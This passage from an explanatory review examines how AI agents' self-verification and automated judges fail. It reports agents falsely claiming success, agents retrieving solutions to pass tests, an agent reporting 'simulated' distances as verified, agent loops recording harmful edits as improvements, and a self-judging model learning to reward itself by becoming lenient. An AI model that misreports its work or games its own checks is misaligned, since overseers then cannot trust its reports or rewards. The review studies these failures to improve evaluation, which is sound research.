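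Five models then judged about 300 of the runs: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Advani tried five prompts, including one with a checklist and one that removed the agent's last message. The best AUROC for separating false successes from true ones was 0.640, from Sonnet 4.5 without the last message. Three of the judges also received the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.632 with it, and the other two scored about 0.53.

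Advani attributes the poor results to confident wording. On average, three of the judges gave failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower to runs with success phrases than to runs in which the agent admitted failure. Removing the last message helped some judges but not others, perhaps because agents also make confident claims earlier in the run.

These AUROCs come from a deliberately hard set of failures. Advani's labelling selected runs that sounded successful and left out those in which the agent admitted failure, so the judges would probably have done better on the full set of failures. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and the study doesn't show how well newer ones would do.

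A much simpler method did better on the same task. Advani trained classifiers that use only the frequency of words and word pairs, giving more weight to rarer ones. On tasks outside the training data, two of these classifiers had AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.85. A fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a small neural language model, did no better, at 0.83.

The classifiers had an advantage over the judges because they learned from runs with known outcomes in the same kinds of task. When Advani trained them on airline tasks and tested them on retail tasks, or the reverse, their average AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70, only slightly above the best judge. The simplest classifier recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83 when given 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain.

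Some of the classifiers' performance could also come from how the runs were labelled. Every false success contained a success phrase by definition, but Advani did not require one in the true successes, so a classifier might learn the labelling rule instead of signs of failure. This is less likely because removing the 30 most useful words and word pairs barely changed the results, and a classifier that never saw the last message did almost as well. Neither check fully rules it out, because related wording can remain elsewhere in the run.

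Even if the labels caused no problem, the classifier would still be a way to choose runs for a person to inspect, because it has no access to the database. Suppose 70 of 1,000 runs are false successes, about the rate in the classifier's test data. If a team reviews the 100 highest-scoring runs, the published results imply that it will find 50 false successes and 50 false alarms. The other 20 false successes will remain among the 900 runs that nobody reviews.

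Advani also reports that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of review. The published figures don't support that comparison, because they imply that about 7% of the runs used to test the classifier were false successes, compared with about 45% of those used to test the judge. When 45% of runs are false successes, reviewing a tenth of the runs can find at most 22% of the false successes, even with a perfect judge. The AUROCs don't have this problem because they don't depend on how common false successes are.

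The second part of the study, on AppWorld, gives weaker evidence about judges because its comparison included only failed runs. It used published runs by older models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. The agents recorded in a database whether they claimed success or failure, so Advani did not need to search for phrases. The test was to separate false successes from honest failures. A judge asked whether the agent completed the task should say no to both, so a perfect judge would have an AUROC of 0.5. The best judge reached 0.54, and the classifier reached 0.95. The classifier's score shows that it could predict whether an agent would admit failure, not whether the work had succeeded.

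### Checking the same records with a program and a judge

A judge that can look up the final state doesn't have to rely on what the agent claims. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared such a judge with checking programs on tasks in copies of web services such as Slack and the file-storage service Box. A model either wrote a reusable program to check the task or queried the service and gave a verdict itself. Both methods could read the state before and after the agent's run, so neither had better access to the evidence.

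In one comparison of 99 failed and 36 successful outcomes, DeepSeek Flash both wrote the checking programs and served as the judge. The programs accepted 3.5% of the failed outcomes, while the judge accepted 31.7%. However, the programs also accepted fewer of the successful outcomes, 77.8% compared with 98.6% for the judge.

On these figures, with a base rate of 30%, the programs would have a pass reliability of about 90% and the judge about 57%. The programs would therefore be better when accepting bad work is the more serious error, and the judge would be better when rejecting good work is.

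In ordinary runs, the judge did not accept failures at such a high rate. Ning and colleagues also tested both methods on 556 end states from these runs. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of good work accepted and the share of bad work rejected. The judge scored 99.0% and the programs 92.1%. The failures in these runs were probably easier to recognise than those in the first comparison.

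Programs can also fail when the starting state changes. One task was to assign a garden plot to someone without changing the plot's status. The status was "Active" when the model wrote its program, and one program stored that word instead of looking up the initial status each time. In a later version of the task, the plot started as "Dormant", so the program rejected an agent's work that correctly left the status alone and accepted work that wrongly changed it to "Active".

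Such errors were uncommon. Of the 172 programs by DeepSeek Flash and Pro that judged every outcome correctly in the original version of their task, 163 also did so after a change to something the task depended on. Ning and colleagues had told the models that the starting data would vary, so an agent without that warning might more often write a program that works only on the original version.

### Judges for live websites

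On a live website, an evaluator often has no test to run and no database to read. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a judge for this setting called the Universal Verifier. It runs on GPT-5.2 and works from the agent's actions, its final answer and screenshots.

The verifier first writes criteria from the task alone, because Rosset and colleagues had found that a model that writes and scores criteria in one call tends to fit them to what the agent did. For each criterion, the verifier then picks the most relevant screenshots from the whole run, extracts evidence from them and scores the work. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's claim, the verifier scores by the screenshot. It separately checks for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in a shopping cart, before deciding whether the user got what they asked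 for.

Rosset and colleagues compared its verdicts with human verdicts on 106 web runs by the small agent Fara-7B. The table includes two older judges, each with its original model and with GPT-5.2. Agreement is measured with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Judge and model | Agreement with people | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
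| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other (0.53 to 0.57). The older judges improved with GPT-5.2 but still did much worse, so a large part of the difference comes from how the Universal Verifier selects and uses evidence. On another 140 runs, which the researchers had used while developing it, its agreement was 0.64 and it accepted only 1% of failures. The results on the 106 runs are therefore a fairer test.

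The verifier rarely accepts failed runs, but many of its passes can still be wrong when few runs succeed. The published accuracy and F1 imply that agents succeeded in only about 17% of the 106 runs, and that a little over 60% of the runs the verifier passed were correct. On the 140 development runs, where more than half succeeded, almost every pass was correct.

The choice of judge can greatly change an agent's reported success rate. Fara-7B's success rate on the WebVoyager benchmark was 74.6% under the original judge and 37.9% under the Universal Verifier. Even if the Universal Verifier had rejected a third of the successful runs and accepted no failures, the true rate would be only about 57%.

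Human verdicts are also an imperfect standard. After seeing the verifier's reasons, people changed 16.6% of their verdicts, almost always from success to failure because the verifier had identified a problem they had missed. These changes suggest the verifier caught errors that people overlook in a long series of screenshots, though some people may have just deferred to it.

### Faulty tests and broken rules

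Executed checks can also misjudge work, because someone has to decide what they should accept. For example, OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro found tests that reject valid patches. *PatchDiff* (2026), as cited in *CodeMidas* (2026), documents SWE-bench tests that accept incorrect ones.

A learned judge can help find such tests. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, had a model explore each task's repository and decide whether the tests matched the instructions. The model found tests that required a misspelling and tests unrelated to the task. The best version of this judge had an F1 of 81% against human labels of whether tests and instructions matched. Tasks that an agent never solved were much more likely to be low-quality, so repeated failure on a test can suggest that the test is wrong.

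Even a correct test of the final state can miss how the agent got there. A customer-service agent might issue the right refund without making a required identity check. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for such violations in runs that the original tau-bench had counted as successful. They found violations in 27% to 78% of these runs, according to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. They used language models to judge parts of the procedure, so judging errors could have affected the figures.

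Coding agents can also pass tests by looking up the solution. Agents retrieved material containing the solution in 4.3% of the runs that the Qwen Team examined. Of those runs, 72.3% passed the tests, compared with an average of 60.0% across all runs. The tests could not distinguish these patches from the agent's own work, but a judge could look for the retrieval in the trajectory.

### Costs and suitable tasks

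An executed check usually costs more to set up and less to repeat. Raghavendra and colleagues spent an average of $0.50 per task on writing tests and $0.25 on writing a rubric. Running the tests then cost about $0.001 per patch, while scoring against the rubric cost $0.003. With 16 patches per task, the rubric was cheaper overall, at $0.29 compared with $0.52 for the tests. These figures leave out the work of building an environment to run the code, which the benchmark had already supplied.

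For recurring tasks, a program can be a better choice than a learned judge. In Ning and colleagues' comparison, a program took a median of 0.58 seconds to check an outcome, while the judge took 20.69 seconds. It typically took 10 to 12 checks, depending on the model, to recover the cost of writing a program.

The Qwen Team studied several kinds of check as rewards for coding agents and matched each to a type of task:

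- Tests for fixing bugs in existing code
- A judge that operates the finished page in a browser for web interfaces
- Users' reactions for everyday agent work
- An evaluating agent that inspects the whole code base for long projects

The study did not compare all four on the same tasks, so it doesn't establish which is best for any of those tasks. It does give a reason to judge web interfaces by using them, because the code's length could bias judges that only read the code.

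| Check | What it can see | Typical error | Cost | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | How the code behaves on chosen inputs | Passes code that fails on other inputs, or rejects a valid solution | Needs a working environment; about $0.50 per task to write, then very little per patch | Bugs and functions with definite expected results |
| Program that inspects the final state | Records before and after the run | Rejects a valid outcome its author did not foresee; misses broken rules along the way | Under a second per check, once written | Repeated tasks in databases and web services |
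| Learned judge that reads the patch or trajectory | Code, tool results and the agent's claims | Accepts a plausible patch or a confident claim | At least one model call per check; no environment needed | Choosing among attempts; checking how the agent worked |
| Learned judge with a rubric | Whatever evidence each criterion calls for | Rejects good work over a criterion that is too strict | About $0.25 per coding task for the rubric, then very little per patch; more for long runs with screenshots | Live websites and requirements that are hard to test |
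| Word-frequency classifier | The wording of the run | Raises many false alarms and works poorly in a new domain | About a millisecond per run, after training on labelled runs | Choosing which runs a person should inspect |

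## How do self-evaluation errors add up over the steps of one run?

Most steps in an agent's run depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent that reconciles a company's accounts has to find the right files, read the figures, add them up and write the total into a report. A mistake at any of these steps can make the report wrong.

If a run succeeds only when all n of its steps succeed, and each step succeeds with probability p independently of the others, then the run succeeds with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.95, a run of 5 steps succeeds 77% of the time, a run of 20 steps 36% and a run of 50 steps 8%.

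Small gains in accuracy per step therefore matter a great deal in long runs. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the same formula to calculate how many steps a run can have before its chance of success falls to one half. If p is the accuracy per step, that number is ln(0.5)/ln(p), which is about 14 steps at 95% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%.

### Adding a check at every step

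Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, extends the formula to an agent that checks each step and tries to correct whatever the check flags. The extension needs four rates:

- The catch rate c is the share of wrong steps that the check flags. This is the error detection rate, written d in the earlier formula for pass reliability.
- The fix rate r is the share of flagged wrong steps that the agent then repairs.
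- The false-alarm rate f is the share of correct steps that the check flags.
- The breakage rate b is the share of false alarms in which the agent spoils a correct step by "correcting" it.

A step can end up correct in two ways. Either it was correct and the agent did not spoil it, which has probability p(1 − fb), or it was wrong and the agent caught and repaired it, which has probability (1 − p)cr. The chance that a step ends up correct is therefore

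p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr,

and the run succeeds with probability (p′)ⁿ. Subtracting p from p′ leaves (1 − p)cr − pfb, so the check helps only if

(1 − p)cr > pfb.

In other words, the agent has to repair more steps than it breaks.

Suppose an agent works in runs of 20 steps, and each step has a probability p = 0.95 of being correct. Its self-check catches 60% of errors, and the agent repairs half of those it catches. The check also raises a false alarm on 10% of correct steps. Over 50 runs, or 1,000 steps, the agent makes 50 errors, catches 30 and repairs 15. It also gets false alarms on 95 of the 950 correct steps. The check reduces the total number of errors if the agent breaks 5% of those 95 steps, which adds about 5 errors, but increases it if the agent breaks 20%, which adds 19.

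| | Steps that end up correct | 20-step runs that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 95.0% | 36% |
| Check with b = 0.05 | 96.0% | 44% |
| Check with b = 0.2 | 94.6% | 33% |

The break-even breakage rate in this example is about 16%. It is lower for a better agent, which has fewer errors to repair and more correct steps to spoil. If the agent gets 99% of steps right, even the check with b = 0.05 lowers the success rate of a 20-step run from 82% to 79%. GPT-4 was in a similar position in Huang and colleagues' experiment on school mathematics.

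Dastidar argues that a helpful check is more valuable in longer runs. This is true in relative terms, since with b = 0.05 the check multiplies the chance of success by 1.06 over 5 steps, 1.24 over 20 and 1.71 over 50. But the gain in percentage points peaks at around 20 steps and then shrinks, because very long runs nearly always fail with or without the check.

### Rates measured in one company's product

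Arunabh Dastidar, the founder and chief executive of Leni Inc., also estimates some of these rates from a product in use, the company's AI business analyst. The Leni team built the system, trained its checking models and ran the tests, so the company has a commercial interest in the results. Dastidar acknowledges this in the paper and notes that nobody has independently replicated the work.

The estimates come from 400 spreadsheet tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 edits a workbook using a software library that does not calculate formulas, so the model cannot see the results. The spreadsheet program LibreOffice then recalculates the workbook, and a small model trained for this check compares the new values with the task. If the small model flags a problem, Opus 4.6 tries to fix it.

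The check ran on 397 of the tasks. It flagged 8 workbooks, all of which were wrong, and Opus 4.6 repaired 6 of them. It passed the other 389, of which 32 were wrong. The catch rate was therefore 8 out of 40, or 20%, and the fix rate was 6 out of 8, or 75%. The check flagged none of the 357 correct workbooks, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below about 1%, and we have no data for estimating the breakage rate. The catch and fix rates rest on very few cases, so the catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 35%, and the fix rate from 41% to 93%.

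A 20% catch rate is well below the 61% average for Luo and colleagues' terminal agents. Those agents were checking their first complete attempts. Leni's scaffold had the model validate its work before the recalculation, so the model had probably already fixed many of the easier errors.

Applied to every step of the 20-step example, the Leni rates would raise the success rate from 36% to 42%. That is almost as much as the check with a 60% catch rate and b = 0.05 achieves, because the Leni check raises no false alarms and so never breaks correct work. This is only an illustration, since the Leni rates describe whole tasks and the formula needs rates per step. The paper also reports that the share of tasks rescued matches the formula's (1 − p)cr. This match does not test the formula, because all three rates come from the same counts, so 40/397 × 8/40 × 6/8 must equal 6/397, the share rescued.

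The Leni team did not find the predicted benefit for longer runs either. The check had seemed to help more on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need many tool calls, than on spreadsheets, but the GAIA score in an earlier company report, 77.6%, mixed single attempts with the best of several. The difference disappeared after Dastidar corrected the score to 75.2%, and the paper now calls the prediction untested.

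The spreadsheet check is not strictly self-verification, because a different model does the comparing. When the team gave that job back to Opus 4.6, the number of rescued tasks fell from 6 to 2. This fits other evidence that models judge their own work leniently, but the difference is only 4 tasks out of 400, or 1 percentage point. It comes from single runs, and the paper treats differences of less than about 3 points as unresolved. The team also did not try a large model from another company, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from using an independent judge and how much from special training.

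### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that steps are independent and equally hard. On some simple tasks, random errors explain the results well. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models an explicit procedure for a disk-moving puzzle and found that the drop in accuracy on longer versions fitted a build-up of small random errors, not a failure of reasoning.

Average accuracy per step is not enough to predict how many runs will succeed, because difficulty varies between steps and between tasks. Suppose 18 of the 20 steps are certain to succeed and the other two each succeed half the time. Average accuracy is still 95%, but only 25% of runs succeed, compared with 36% when every step has the same 95% chance. If instead every step succeeds in half the tasks, and each step in the other half succeeds 90% of the time, the average is again 95%, but 56% of runs succeed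 because the errors are concentrated in the harder tasks.

The formula also counts a run as failed once the check on a step misses an error. This overestimates failure for agents that find problems later, as some of Luo and colleagues' terminal agents did. But later steps also use the wrong result, and their checks can then fail to catch the error. If an agent gets a total wrong at step 3 and divides it by 12 at step 7, a check that repeats the division will pass the wrong monthly average.

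Finally, a check may be more likely to miss the kinds of error that the model tends to make, as happens when copies of a model share a mistake. This matters most when a developer adds more checks. Suppose the agent in the example (with b = 0.05) runs a second check at each step and acts if either one flags a problem. If the two checks miss errors independently, together they catch 84% of them, and the success rate rises from 44% to 46%. If both checks miss the same errors, the catch rate stays at 60%, and the extra false alarms lower the success rate to 41%.

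### Errors in the history lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's accuracy stays constant over a run. They gave each model a dictionary pairing 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure had to be an error in carrying out the steps.

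All but the two smallest Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were almost perfect on the first turn when they answered without reasoning beforehand. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have had about a 50% chance of reaching turn 69 without one.

Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy still fell as the run went on, so the decline reflects new mistakes rather than old ones carried forward.

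The two likely causes were the growing length of the conversation and the growing number of the model's own errors in it. To separate them, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy was still below its starting level in the smaller models, which shows the effect of length. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that it arises because models learn to predict likely continuations of text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

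Larger models were more accurate than smaller ones over long runs, but they were no better at handling earlier errors. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. Their accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors in the history rose.

Asking the models at each turn to verify their previous total, and to recalculate it from the beginning if necessary, did not solve the problem. Gemma3 models that wrote out their reasoning did better at first, but the checks took up so much context that the models ran out of it sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode barely improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking. By turn 100, a full recalculation means looking up and adding 100 numbers, which is harder than the step being checked.

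The Qwen3 result is weaker evidence about self-conditioning than it may seem, because these models showed no self-conditioning to correct in reasoning mode. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to complete tasks rather than continue a pattern, and the scaffold removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models thought about each turn afresh. Their reasoning also did not refer back to their earlier answers. Prompting Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not prevent self-conditioning.

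Shorter contexts helped models without a reasoning mode. Gemma3-12B stayed accurate for longer when the researchers kept only the most recent turns of the conversation, and it did better the fewer turns they kept. Dropping older turns works in this task because the latest total contains everything the model needs from them. An agent working on a large code base usually can't discard its history so freely.

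In agents' ordinary tasks, it is much harder to tell whether past errors cause later ones. Sinha and colleagues read existing annotations of failed runs and estimated that 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% in a simulated web shop and 48% in a simulated household resembled self-conditioning, in that the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes. But an agent may also repeat a mistake because it never knew how to do that part of the task, so these percentages do not show that the earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

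### Errors that later steps preserve

A model can also carry an old error forward without making any new ones. Sinha and colleagues found that models made almost no errors when looking up numbers or adding pairs of numbers as separate tasks, but had more trouble keeping a running total. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) later scored three parts of a task separately within the same run.

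Serval had Qwen3-8B, without its reasoning mode, process a ledger of 400 records one at a time. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had processed so far, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. Serval ran this 20 times and repeated the experiment on a second machine.

The counter never failed in 8,000 steps, and errors in copying and adding stayed at roughly 4 or 5 per 1,000 steps. Errors in recognising duplicates rose from 1.9 per 1,000 steps in the first half to 11 in the second. In most of the later errors, the model either missed a repeat of a code from at least 150 steps earlier or wrongly called a new code a duplicate. The rate also rose in runs with no earlier errors of any kind, although only five duplicate-recognition errors occurred in the second half of these runs on each machine. Self-conditioning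 may therefore not be needed to explain the rise.

Serval then planted a single error by adding 10 to the count in one of the model's own lines, at about step 100, in its history. In all 20 runs, the model's count was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. Each new count was exactly one more than the last, so by Sinha and colleagues' measure the model would have made no further mistakes. Checking only whether each step followed from the one before would have found no error in these later lines.

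An outside reminder of the correct count before every record brought all 20 runs back to the right value within two steps. A single reminder was less reliable. In another experiment, Serval put irrelevant text before each record, which made the counter fail in 15 of 20 runs. Each of those 15 runs got one reminder after its first error. Five never recovered, four recovered but later failed again, four recovered and stayed correct until the experiment ended at step 200, and one recovered only briefly. In the remaining run, the error came too late to judge the reminder's effect. When the reminder came before every record instead, the counter did not fail in any of the 20 runs.

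Useful text also disrupted the counter. Adding a list of the codes already seen reduced errors in recognising duplicates, but the counter then failed in every run. Many agents use memory systems that insert text in a similar way, so a developer who adds one would need to test other functions as well as the one it is meant to improve.

These results come from one small model without reasoning, on one artificial task with a very simple counter. The experimenter's program computed the reminders, so they were always correct. An agent that computes its own reminders could repeat a wrong value.

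### Evidence that agents did not use

If agents often carry an error forward, their runs should sometimes contain information that contradicts it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for such information in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Of these runs, 29 were from Magentic-One, 59 from CaptainAgent and 7 from other systems. Most of the tasks were questions that required web searches or programming.

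In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence in the trajectory contradicted the error before the run failed. In 41 of those 68 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents therefore failed to act on the evidence in 60 of the 68 runs (88%) and acted on it in only 7.

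In the Magentic-One and CaptainAgent runs, the median error arose 18% of the way through, which left plenty of time for contrary evidence to appear. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response completely removed the error. Typically, an agent changed its next action but kept the mistaken belief.

The study included only failed runs, so the 88% overstates how often agents ignore contrary evidence. If an agent notices a contradiction, corrects the error and completes the task, its run is a success and is left out of the sample. This also helps explain why no response completely removed the error, since a run in which one did would probably have succeeded. Researchers would have to examine successful runs as well to measure how often agents use contrary evidence.

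The labels are also uncertain. Claude annotated every trajectory from written instructions, and Wang and colleagues have not yet measured how often people would agree with its labels. Claude also knew that the runs had failed, and contradictions are easier to see in hindsight. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and Claude placed the origin of the error within one step of that mistake in 59% of them. This gives some support to the labels for where errors began, but it does not test the labels for contrary evidence.

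The sample was not random either. Wang and colleagues annotated 96 of 203 available trajectories before their budget ran out, and left one out because its final answer was correct. In 16 of the 29 Magentic-One runs, a content filter at the model's provider crashed the system, and the scaffold then submitted an answer that no agent had written. Some of those agents might have used the evidence if the run had continued.

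### A million steps without an error

Voting is another way to stop errors from accumulating. The scaffold samples the same step from a model several times and accepts the answer that wins the vote, instead of asking the model whether its answer is right. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* to complete the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

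The system made a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model without a reasoning mode, for every vote on every move. Each call included the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the resulting position. The system kept making calls until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then passed that answer's position to the next step.

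If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the chance that the right answer wins by a margin of k votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If each vote is right 95% of the time (p = 0.95) and an answer needs a three-vote lead to win (k = 3), the right answer wins 99.985% of the time, and a 20-step run succeeds 99.7% of the time instead of 36%. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, roughly what the model achieved on this puzzle, the wrong answer would win about once in a billion steps. A million-step run would almost certainly succeed with voting and almost certainly fail without it. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

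This calculation requires votes to be independent, but Meyerson and colleagues found that some errors were correlated. Very long or wrongly formatted answers were more often wrong, and they made it more likely that the first two votes on a step would both be wrong. The system therefore discarded such answers and asked the model again. One step still needed 18 rounds of voting, but the system completed the puzzle without an error.

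Several features of the puzzle made voting sufficient:

- The researchers supplied a correct strategy, so the model only had to carry it out.
- The current position and the previous move contained everything the model needed. Each call could therefore start without a history, and self-conditioning could not build up.
- Every position had one correct next move in a fixed format, so a program could count identical answers.
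- The right answer was more likely than any wrong one at each step.
- The model rarely made the same error twice. In two separate passes over 10,000 random steps, it got no step wrong both times.

Few of an agent's ordinary tasks have all these features. For example, two correct patches for the same bug rarely match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could decide whether two answers are equivalent, but its errors would then affect the vote.

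Sinha and colleagues also tried voting on their running total, but it helped Gemma3-12B only marginally. One probable reason is that every vote came from a model reading the same growing history, including the same past mistakes.

### Steps that a model usually gets wrong

Voting can also fail when each call starts afresh. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) compared the Towers of Hanoi with Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of coloured pieces on a line swap places by sliding and jumping. They again supplied the strategy and made a separate call for each move. Checkers Jumping with 12 pieces on each side takes only 168 moves, far fewer than the puzzle that Meyerson and colleagues solved.

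In tests of the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% at every step. In Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors at most steps but was wrong more than half the time at a few. Taking more votes at such a step makes the right answer less likely to win. If each vote has a 40% chance of going to the right answer and a 60% chance of going to one wrong answer, and voting stops when one answer leads by three, the right answer wins only 23% of the time. With a required lead of ten, it wins less than 2% of the time.

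The success rates of o4-mini show the effect of these steps.

| Method | 11 pieces per side | 12 pieces per side |
|---|---|---|
| One call per move | 14% | 0% |
| One call per move, with voting | 76% | 16% |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% |

Pushkin and Abbé's own method, LEAD, first asks the model for several answers to the current step and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and LEAD takes a vote among those predictions' answers for the current step. A wrong move may lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to revise it. But if every first answer contains the same mistake, LEAD accepts it without looking ahead.

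The hard steps also differed from one model to another. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that combining several models could help, since one model may be reliable at a step that another usually gets wrong.

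## What happens when a model's verdicts steer its later work or its training?

An agent's verdict can have effects long after the run that produced it. Suppose an agent works on a website over many sessions and keeps every change it judges to be an improvement. Its weights stay the same, but each wrong verdict leaves a worse website for the next session to build on. Verdicts can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. A wrong verdict then changes the model, and if that model is also the judge, its later verdicts can change too.

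### When a verdict decides which changes to keep

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, ran a small pilot of the first kind of loop. An agent edited a web service's sign-up pages to maximize sign-ups. In each of six cycles, the agent made a change, and a gate kept or reverted it. A program that the agent could not reach simulated a fixed group of users and counted the sign-ups. The count depended on whether the page had a clear sign-up button, how large the page was, how many steps signing up took, and how long the text was.

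The pilot compared three gates. The first accepted any change that the agent claimed was an improvement. In the second, a stronger model decided after reading the full files, the edits and its own past verdicts, but not the sign-up counts. The third accepted a change only if sign-ups rose. Each gate had three runs, for a total of 54 cycles. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but 56% of the changes brought none.

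| Gate | Changes accepted, out of 6 | Accepted changes that brought no improvement | Most sign-ups reached | Sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's claim | 6.0 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger judge | 3.0 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured sign-ups | 2.7 | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The figures are averages over three runs. The 0% in the last row follows from the gate's rule, so it isn't a finding.

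Every gate ended well above the starting average of 33.3 sign-ups, because the first page had obvious faults and the agent fixed them early. Accepting all of the agent's claims then lost 19% of the best result. In one run, the agent removed two steps, rewrote the page with a clear button and removed a verification step, which raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. It then added a line about other customers, an email field and a testimonial. Each addition lowered the count, which ended at 91, but the loop recorded all six changes as improvements.

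The stronger judge was more critical, but its results rest on very few cases. It rejected three of the eight real improvements (38%) and six of the ten bad changes, and the four bad changes it accepted reduced sign-ups. The difference between those rejection rates is too small to show that it did better than chance. One of its three wrong rejections is debatable. The agent had removed email verification, and the judge objected that this would only add unverified sign-ups. The simulation counted the change as an improvement, but a real company might well agree with the judge.

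The judge could detect that an edit made the page longer, but could not predict how the simulated users would react. Park and Choi therefore added a second task with five requirements that anyone could check in the files, such as exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The same judge made no false acceptances on this task. When the gate relied on the agent's claims instead, half of the accepted changes still achieved nothing, although these were mostly harmless additions.

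The agent benefited from the third gate even without seeing the sign-up counts. When Park and Choi told it only whether a change had been accepted, the runs ended at 110.0 sign-ups on average, close to the 113.0 reached when it saw the counts. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from discarding bad changes, although three runs per version are too few to detect a modest difference.

The pilot used one agent, one judge and simulated users. The researchers chose how strongly each page feature affected sign-ups, so the 56% and 44% depend on those choices. Real sign-ups also vary by chance and arrive late, so a gate that accepts any rise would also make mistakes. The self-report gate, by design, accepted any edit that came with a claimed benefit, and nobody asked the agent to look for faults in its change. Its results show what happens when a loop accepts edits based on such claims, but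 not how well the agent could have judged its work if asked to find faults.

Park and Choi designed the pilot after observing a real web service whose agent had run for 61 cycles over six weeks. The loop accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while sign-ups, payments and visits were zero or flat. It counted a new analysis as progress, so even a cycle whose analysis identified the stagnation could pass. This is a single case with no comparison, and the service might have failed to grow under any gate.

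### How shared weights open a second route to reward

When a model's own verdicts serve as its rewards, it can gain reward without improving its work. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Soft-SVeRL* by training a 7-billion-parameter language model to follow instructions with several requirements. Another model had turned each instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, so a request for three bullet points about Paris that avoid the word "travel" would become three questions. The model in training wrote answers and judged them against the checklist, and its reward rose with the share of items it judged to be met.

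If the judge is a separate model with fixed weights, the model in training can raise its reward only by writing answers that the judge scores higher. If the same weights both write and judge the answers, an update can also raise the reward by making the judging more lenient.

Suppose the reward is the share of requirements that the judge marks as met. If the answers meet 60 of 100 requirements, and the judge passes 90% of the met ones and 30% of the unmet ones, the reward is (54 + 12)/100, or 0.66. If the answers improve until they meet 80 requirements, the reward rises to (72 + 6)/100, or 0.78. It also rises to 0.78 if the answers stay the same and the judge starts passing 60% of the unmet requirements. Perfect answers would get a reward of only 0.9 from the original judge, while any answers would get 1 from a judge that passes every requirement.

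Without safeguards, the model did drift in this direction. Its measured reward rose while its score on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by training step 400. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse".

Their remedy has three parts:

- The model judges each checklist item several times, which makes the reward less noisy.
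- It also trains as a judge, on examples with known labels and on its own recent answers. For the recent answers, an item counts as met if at least 75% of the votes say yes and as unmet if at most 37.5% do. Items in between are left out.
- A penalty lowers the rate of yes votes on answers that did not pass the whole checklist. It applies only to items with at least one yes vote.

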